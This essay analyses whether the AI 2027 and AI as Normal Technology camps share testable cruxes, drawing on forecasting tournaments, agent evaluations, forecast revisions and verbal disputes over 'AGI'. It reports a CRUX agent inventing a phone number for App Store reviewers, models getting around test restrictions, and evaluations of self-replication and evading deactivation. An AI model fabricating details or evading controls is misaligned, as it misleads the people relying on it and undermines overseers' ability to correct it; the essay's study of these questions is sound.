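The third row also weakens one of the agreements. Both teams accept that "if strong AGI arrives within a decade, things won't be normal," but for different reasons. For Narayanan and Kapoor, such an arrival would mean that their framework had failed, while the other team regards it as the likely result of current trends. Sabien would count a shared if-then statement as progress, and this looks like one, but neither side can use it to predict what will happen next.

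### Four models of automated research

The workshop's own report, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, goes further into the reasons for the disagreement. Larsen was one of its authors. The organisers repeatedly found that participants talked past one another because they had different mental models of how automation proceeds. The report sets out four:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way as progress accelerates.
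- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research, but each round yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks but can't do others, and those others limit the whole process.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Amdahl's law, from computer science, limits how much AI can speed up research if it can help with only part of the work. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work a hundred times faster and cannot help with the remaining 20%. The work then takes 20.8% of the time it used to, so research runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time at all, research would run only 5 times faster. Someone who believes in the explosion model can accept this arithmetic and reply that AI will soon learn to do the remaining 20%.

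This is why Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. They describe two groups, one that expects rapid progress to superintelligence and one that expects a plateau, and each can explain away evidence against its view. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone in the first group can blame the software tools and expect a sudden jump in performance once the tools improve. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, someone in the second can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the next obstacle is now closer.

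### Evidence that could separate the views

Toner and colleagues are more hopeful about the narrower question of how far an AI that can automate AI research would succeed at other things. They single out sample efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and serial experimentation, which is the need to run real trials one after another because each result shapes the next design. If such an AI also learns unfamiliar tasks from little data and can do much of its trial and error in simulation, its effects could spread very fast. Otherwise they would lag, which might leave governments time to respond.

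Sample efficiency is a better candidate for a shared crux than anything in the eleven points. The two teams had already argued about it, though they hadn't settled on it as their question. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which can improve. Both sides accept that development took this long but disagree about whether safety limits or inefficient learning caused the delay. Measurements of sample efficiency over time would bear directly on that disagreement.

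Evidence about research itself is harder to get. Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels, from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower levels, and whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work to do, as the expanding-pie model predicts. AI companies hold much of this information and disclose it inconsistently, so the transparency that both teams want would also help resolve their dispute.

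Later in 2026, a group that included Narayanan, Kapoor and two of the CSET report's authors, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team, tested some of the upper rungs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' versions, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats.

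Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Even a larger study with the same outcome would be consistent with both views. Amdahl's law would lead one to expect that outcome, but as Lifland has noted, some people think that automating coding would be enough to make it feasible to automate the other research skills. For them, the more important part of the result is that the engineering worked.

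### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the search for an intermediate position is mostly a mistake. Their guide describes the two views as coherent worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence, so someone who combines parts of both risks contradicting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, as a result, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

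They also think the two sides talk past each other, for example about self-improving AI. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it thinks a loop of self-improvement would make every argument about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor say this isn't a crux for them, since the bottlenecks they care about would remain. In a footnote, however, they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such a loop.

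The two teams also disagree about the present. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions to show that AI spreads quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures probably measure different things, and a shared definition of "use" might resolve some of the disagreement. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each camp seems to grow more certain as evidence accumulates.

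Their case against a middle ground is weaker than it appears. Elsewhere in the guide, they explain that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Such a reader might expect AI to spread slowly through the economy but doubt that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. This intermediate position matters for policy because it combines a long timetable with a strong reason to use the time for alignment research.

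In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (March 2026) look for common ground in aims instead of forecasts. They want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies, and they name two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and a global security architecture must keep rivals stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper, describes the opposing camps as those who insist on rapid advancement and those who see an existential threat. Yuan was most struck by the claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination.

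Shared aims could help negotiators, but they do not settle which plan to choose. Advocates of a halt want to preserve human agency, and so do people who fear that a rival would use superintelligence to dominate them. The two groups disagree about which danger is greater and which agreements would hold.

### Beyond the horizon, or different models?

The search may have failed because the cruxes concern events more than a few years away. If both sides expect much the same world until strong AGI is close, no short-term question can separate their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's results fit this explanation, since its two groups differed much more about the rest of the century than about events before 2030.

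The other explanation is that the two sides share the forecasts but draw different conclusions from them. For example, two people could both give AI an 80% chance of beating experts on most benchmarks by 2028 but disagree about what that implies.

| Chance of strong AGI by 2035 | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 2.8% | 47.2 |
| If AI beats the benchmarks | 60% | 3% | 57 |
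| If it does not | 10% | 2% | 8 |

The two sides agree completely on how likely each benchmark result is, yet the more likely result would push them further apart. Weighted by the probabilities they share, the expected gap is still 47.2 points. As with the forecasters' questions, when two sides agree on how likely an event is, neither should expect it to narrow their dispute, and this applies to every event on a list of shared forecasts.

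Steve Newman, who helped write the CSET report, discussed the first explanation with Lifland in 2026 on his blog, Second Thoughts. Newman had written that the two views "do not diverge" in their predictions before strong AGI. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could help decide between them until then. He expected plenty of earlier evidence, but thought it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that in practice people wouldn't update their views. Newman agreed that he had overstated this and changed the phrase to "do not diverge much".

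Distance in time can't fully explain the disagreement, because the teams also disagree about what doctors do now and what today's benchmarks measure. The teams' different models explain both these disputes and the differences in their long-term forecasts. Distance in time still affects when the disagreement can be settled, because an observation that both models allow can't decide between them.

If the first explanation is right, the two sides could extend their joint essay past 2029 and each describe the earliest signs of the future they expect. This would be difficult for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that detailed long-range scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. If the second is right, each side could write down what it would conclude if AI mastered the benchmarks, or if it learned a new trade from a few examples. Kahneman's experience is a reason to record the answers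 before the results come in. A reader of the Asterisk essay similarly asked what observable evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The authors had promised to keep working on joint metrics, but the essay doesn't name any.

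## When evidence arrived, did beliefs and plans move?

Some of the evidence this reader asked for has since arrived, so we can test cruxes as well as name them. If a belief is a crux for someone's plan, new evidence about it should change their forecast, and a large enough change in the forecast should change the plan.

How much a forecast must change before the plan should change depends on where the person started. In the earlier calculation, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and delay as a loss of 2. If delay also halves the risk, it becomes worthwhile once the risk passes 4%. Someone who moves from 3% to 5% should start recommending delay, while someone who moves from 25% to 50% should keep recommending it. So a plan that stays the same after a large revision may still depend on the forecast.

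### The 2022 tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 169 participants' predictions. Four of the questions were about AI performance, and both groups underestimated progress on all four.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
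|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were also wrong, but they gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI should afterwards place about 79% of their trust in the experts. Todd (2026) found a similar ranking in a later and wider review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

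Two climate technologies fell short of expectations. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Because this made their forecasts less accurate on climate technology, their better record on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

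Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the results don't show that better forecasters were more or less worried. But this analysis only compares people with one another. A test of a crux would need to follow the same people over time to see whether the olympiad result changed what they expected for 2100.

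### The joint essay after a year

The two teams' joint essay in Asterisk contains forecasts for 2027 to 2029, so most of them are not yet due. Their status in December 2026 is still informative.

| Shared forecast, November 2025 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Overtaken, at least in mathematics |
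| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands | Open |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but some of the *AI 2027* team have probably abandoned it |

The forecast about science failed first. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026) could already cite novel contributions by AI to theoretical physics in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A defender of the forecast can point out that it said "independently", and that people still choose many of the problems and often guide the work. When Kirgis and colleagues set agents to open-ended research in July, the agents did poorly when they had to make those choices themselves. Still, both teams had expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, and AI's role in science already looks different.

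Benchmarks are the clearest case of a shared prediction that did not resolve a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high scores would not show that AI could do the underlying jobs. In the spring of 2026, they and their co-authors accepted that AI was saturating most major benchmarks, but argued that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. This was consistent with their earlier view, but it means benchmark scores could never have been a crux for them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the same difference between Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects advanced AI to take decades. People like Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress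 towards human-level AI.

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over. Companies now sell agents that browse and buy things for their users. Whether these agents meet his condition depends on how often one may fail and still count as working, which the condition as reported doesn't specify.

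### CRUX

A few months after the two teams promised joint metrics, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced CRUX, short for "Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations", in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The project gives AI agents long, messy tasks in real settings, lets people help with incidental obstacles, and examines in detail what the agents did.

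CRUX is probably not the promised joint project. Its 17 named authors include Narayanan and Kapoor, along with Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who worked on the CSET report. Nobody from the *AI 2027* team is listed, and neither is Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two sides together. CRUX also has a different stated purpose, which is to find the upper limit of what agents can do and to warn institutions early. The joint metrics were supposed to show which of two futures is approaching.

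In the first test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the rest of the process than in the code, including signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and dealing with reviewers. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only about $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

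This is strong evidence that such an agent can do the task, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that each of these evaluations has a sample size of one and can't be reproduced exactly, and that chance may matter more than the difference between two agents. The team also spent about eight hours preparing the agent's computer and accounts, and made two practice runs, so the result is weak evidence of how well assistants meant to work without setup would perform.

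### How one result can confirm two views

Someone who expects rapid automation can accurately say that, for the price of a meal, an agent dealt with a bureaucracy it didn't control, while someone who expects slow adoption can just as accurately cite the invented phone number, the lost login details and the ten-day wait for human reviewers.

Made-up numbers show how both people could end up more confident. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success under the fast view and a 60% chance under the slow view. Suppose also that, if the agent succeeds, the chance of embarrassing errors along the way is 60% under the fast view and 90% under the slow view. Success with errors then has a 54% probability under both views, so it should not change anyone's mind. But a person who is 90% sure of the fast view and counts only the success will become 93% sure, as will a person who is 90% sure of the slow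 view and counts only the errors.

In February 2026, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, had Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Users complained that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional beginner's program, without extra set-up. Opinions of the project diverged sharply, and Kapoor and colleagues think one reason was that the project had not specified what it was measuring. It was very impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less so as a test of whether they produce software that people can use.

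Their remedy is for evaluators to say beforehand what they are measuring and what the results would imply. This helps, but a crux also requires each side to give a probability for the whole result before seeing it. CRUX would be a good place to do this, since its members have "a range of expectations about the future of AI".

### The 2030 question on dangerous capabilities

The best shared crux for the opposed forecasters of 2023 is whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

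During 2026, AI companies and government testers disclosed several cases of models getting around restrictions during tests and acting on real outside systems. These incidents make the question look less speculative than it did in 2023, but they don't answer it. Answering it requires an evaluator's conclusion about a combination of abilities, and breaking into a system demonstrates only some of them. No evaluator appears to have published such a conclusion, so the question remains open with four years to run. It may also be hard to settle, because evading deactivation could mean restarting a copy on a rented computer or, far harder, hiding inside secured computing clusters.

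*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that theoretical arguments for AI risk typically did not persuade the sceptics, but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would lead them to update. The incidents are an early test of whether they do. Any updates may well be small, since "Blake", the sceptic in the median pair, expected even a full yes to raise his estimate only slightly. People may also interpret the incidents differently, because a worried person can focus on models crossing boundaries that their developers had set, while a calmer one can focus on developers discovering the problem in tests and reporting it.

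### The forecast revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which has also published a plan, is the best-documented case of a group changing its forecast. Over nineteen months, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts moved both earlier and later. The forecasts concern different milestones, so the dates in the table show the direction of change better than its size.

| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast | What the group recommended |
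|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median for strong AGI: 2028 | Nothing; *AI 2027* was a prediction |
| November 2025 | Median for strong AGI: 2030 | With Narayanan and Kapoor: transparency, audits, government expertise |
| Spring 2026 | Median for fully automated coding: mid-2028, previously late 2029 | No new plan |
| July and August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China; tentative proposals for domestic regulation |
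| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Pause or "pace" development now, then an international agreement |

In the first row, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". The spring change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines.

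The largest revision came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Those at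 the upper end can hardly still hold that strong AGI will "probably not" arrive before 2029.

This is what an honest response to a surprise should look like, though much depends on one report. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and could not yet explain why their model had been wrong. Some of their simpler extrapolations, which don't all rely on METR's estimate, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

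The AI Futures Project was not alone. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. On his account, much of the change in belief came from people accepting evidence they had discounted until a source they trusted repeated it. Similarly, the sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 project had each expected to learn most from a change of mind on their own side.

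The group's recommendations changed much less than its forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and pointed to their July plan for the agreement. The initial emergency pause and the urgency are new, but the reasons for slowing down are largely the same: companies are not on track to align such a system, and China could probably steal the method for training it. The date of arrival seems to be a crux for what the group wants done first, but not for whether it wants a slowdown.

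Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano make different forecasts but give much the same advice. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, yet he also concludes that "We need more time". He adds that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence comes in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when superintelligence comes later. He reports that Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, also wants a pause.

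None of this is a hard test of the plan, because shorter timelines strengthen the case for slowing down. The group would have made the same recommendation in November whether its beliefs drove the plan or merely accompanied it. Good news, such as a year of stalled progress or a convincing advance in alignment, would be a harder test. The group's timelines lengthened during 2025, but it had not yet published a plan that it could have relaxed.

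Narayanan and Kapoor's side has been similarly stable. After an agent came close to publishing an app by itself, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple, advised app stores to prepare for a flood of automated submissions, and argued that early warnings give institutions time to build resilience. They treated the new evidence of what AI could do as a reason for the advice Narayanan and Kapoor had already given in 2025.

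### An hour of argument at Harvard

Most people meet this debate through arguments rather than forecasting models. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard event immediately before and after it. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

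Eighty-nine people answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven wide ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range in the second survey, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

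| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so their row mainly shows that the event did not alarm them. The other rows suggest that people change their minds mainly in response to new arguments, which would help explain why the 2023 sceptics barely changed their forecasts after eight weeks. Some of the changes may not reflect lasting beliefs. The survey had no comparison group or follow-up, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher numbers.

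Attendees also rated their agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Because so many agreed at the start, any effect of changed forecasts on priorities would be hard to see in these answers.

This kind of agreement doesn't require high forecasts. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%, a tenth of the Harvard audience's starting figure. Yet hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the same sentence about priorities that year. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies went on to build more capable models.

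## Which apparent cruxes are disputes about words?

People may sign the same statement but understand it differently, or reject each other's statements but agree about everything those statements describe. A crux map that records only their words will then put the disagreement in the wrong place.

### Chalmers's test

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The people arguing about whether he goes round the squirrel agree on where they both went.

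Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. In a partly verbal dispute, the parties also disagree about the world. Agreement can be merely verbal too, when people accept the same sentence only because they take it in different senses. Whether a dispute or agreement is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence, so one pair can have a verbal dispute over a sentence that another pair really disagrees about.

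His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the contested word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still dispute, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, ban that as well and repeat.

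One way to check whether a dispute is about words is to ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about, but those who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether he stabbed anyone.

For step 2, Chalmers suggests a rough check of whether the new sentence is part of the old dispute. It is if both parties would accept the original claim once they agreed the sentence was true, and reject the claim once they agreed the sentence was false. This is almost exactly the definition of a double crux, so the method amounts to looking for a double crux without using the contested word.

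### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Many definitions already existed. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and others, described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

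The researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree by several years about when AGI arrived, or whether it has. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came with the early large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. If we drop the word "AGI", Agüera y Arcas is saying that the models are very versatile, and Bach is saying that they learn inefficiently. Someone could believe both, so this part of the dispute is about words.

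Replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI" would not help. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much to serve as a fixed standard, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. If the two researchers still disagree after banning that phrase as well, their disagreement may be about whether a system that learned so inefficiently can pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples. This is the sample-efficiency question that Toner and colleagues singled out.

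### "Strong AGI"

The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams is a harder case because it contains a definition. Strong AGI, in Asterisk, means "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that any notion of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. Chalmers has a version of his test for such cases, which gives each sense its own label:

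- AGI-1 is a system that has these abilities wherever it runs.
- AGI-2 is a system that has them in a particular environment, with the data, tools, permissions and feedback available there.

The second sense has some merit. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out what the goal is, the AGI Society reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Still, a software wrapper is a much smaller part of the environment than the hospitals and courts that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

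Suppose that in 2028 a company has a system that passes every test anyone can devise inside its data centre, but nobody outside has used it. The *AI 2027* team could say that strong AGI had arrived, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say it was too early to tell. That dispute would be largely about what "strong AGI" means. For the same reason, when both teams say strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, they may agree less than they seem to.

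At least three disagreements survive a ban on the term:

- Can a company build a system, mostly inside its own data centres, that could then do almost any cognitive job as well as the best people, or would that take slow feedback from the real world?
- How far do benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work? Both teams accept that there is a gap but disagree about its size.
- Would other safeguards still work on an unaligned system that is more capable than people?

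All three answers affect the choice of plan. The first affects how long governments have, and the third affects whether resilience would be enough. So the dispute is partly about words but mostly about the world. This fits the podcast study, where definitions made up only 4% of the root divergences about existential risk.

The ban also shows how little the teams are saying when they agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. Without the term, their claim is that life would be very different if AI could soon do virtually everything people can, which hardly anyone would deny.

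### "Normal technology", "pause" and "alignment is solved"

Some readers object that a world in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor need not disagree. In the joint essay they expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, and that people would still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems. The objection is mostly to the word "normal". The remaining disagreement is about how many decades this would take and whether people would still be in control at the end.

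Calls for a "pause" differ in what would stop and for how long. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A 2025 statement asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both in a draft bill against building new AI data centres, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented the bill as "a reasonable pause". Less than six months later, Sanders and Casar proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and to ban superintelligence outright.

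The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had no objection to Sanders's public call for an immediate global pause, and could imagine one that lasted for years. But he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and would bind only the United States. Marcus and Sanders might be counted as allies in a poll that asked about "a pause", but they disagree about what would have to happen before development resumed, and whether one country should stop alone.

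"Alignment is solved" could mean that models follow instructions in ordinary use, that researchers accept a theoretical solution, or that a superhuman system would never turn against people. Chalmers advises asking what role a thing has to play instead of what it is. In a transition plan, solving alignment is usually a condition for taking some further step. *AI 2027*, for example, might support handing important decisions to AI systems once someone had rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled. The crux to map is then what evidence would be enough to let an AI run a data centre or a ministry. The "or" suggests that good enough control could also justify the decision.

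### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

The two opposed groups of forecasters in 2023 estimated the probability of a strictly defined catastrophe, either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition had already removed most of the ambiguity that the elimination test is meant to expose, so the gap between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding about the term.

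This definition was precise, but it left out much of what people fear. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity, leaving about eight million people, would not count if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation within ten thousand years. Neither would a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a takeover by AI systems that kept billions of people alive.

People can seem to disagree about AI risk when they only define a term differently. For example, two people might both give extinction a 2% chance and permanent rule by AI over surviving humans a 10% chance. Asked about existential catastrophe, one would say 2% and the other 12%, because only the second person's definition includes AI rule. The Harvard audience's estimates included permanent disempowerment, so they aren't directly comparable with the forecasters' numbers.

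When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, the median was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the sceptics. The ratio between the two medians fell from about 170 under the strict definition to less than five, but the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points.

Neither comparison settles which plan to choose. In the earlier calculation, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, delay counts as a loss of 2, and delay halves the risk. At a risk of 0.12%, the median sceptic would gain 0.06 from halving it, less than the loss from delay, and should proceed. At 7.6%, the gain would be 3.8, and the same person should delay. If the wider set of outcomes were on average only half as bad as extinction, the gain would be 1.9, slightly too little to justify delay. A sceptic's recommendation could therefore depend on which outcomes the question covers and how bad they are,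 even if no forecast changed.

Participants in the study also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. One reader wondered whether this would include people following AI advisers that served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into AI. Different answers to that question may explain some of the gap between the two medians, 2045 and 2450.

### Dismissing a real dispute

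Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to declaring it over. Doing so mistakenly can therefore end an argument that should continue.

In 2023, a team of researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. They may have agreed about the answers it had already given, but they could still disagree about what it would do next. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued in 2019 that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task without giving it any general reasoning ability. If that was true of GPT-4, it should have done badly on problems unlike those in its training data. An analyst who treated the whole dispute as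 one about definitions would have missed this prediction.

The two teams in the joint essay accept one definition of strong AGI but still disagree about real-world feedback. A reader could make the same mistake here and conclude that they had been arguing about a word and have now stopped. The shared definition makes their disagreement easier to see but doesn't settle it, just as two doctors who define cancer the same way can disagree about whether a patient has it.

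### When the definition is the policy

Chalmers makes an exception for words whose use has practical consequences. Whether an act counts as murder or torture may be a verbal question, but the answer can change people's lives, so nobody can simply set it aside.

"AGI" was such a word in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue share would last until AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had arrived. Six months later the companies rewrote the deal. Under the new terms, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies had followed Chalmers's advice to replace the contested word,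 in this case with dates. The contract therefore no longer depended on AGI when Brockman welcomed the AGI era that September, so he could describe AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

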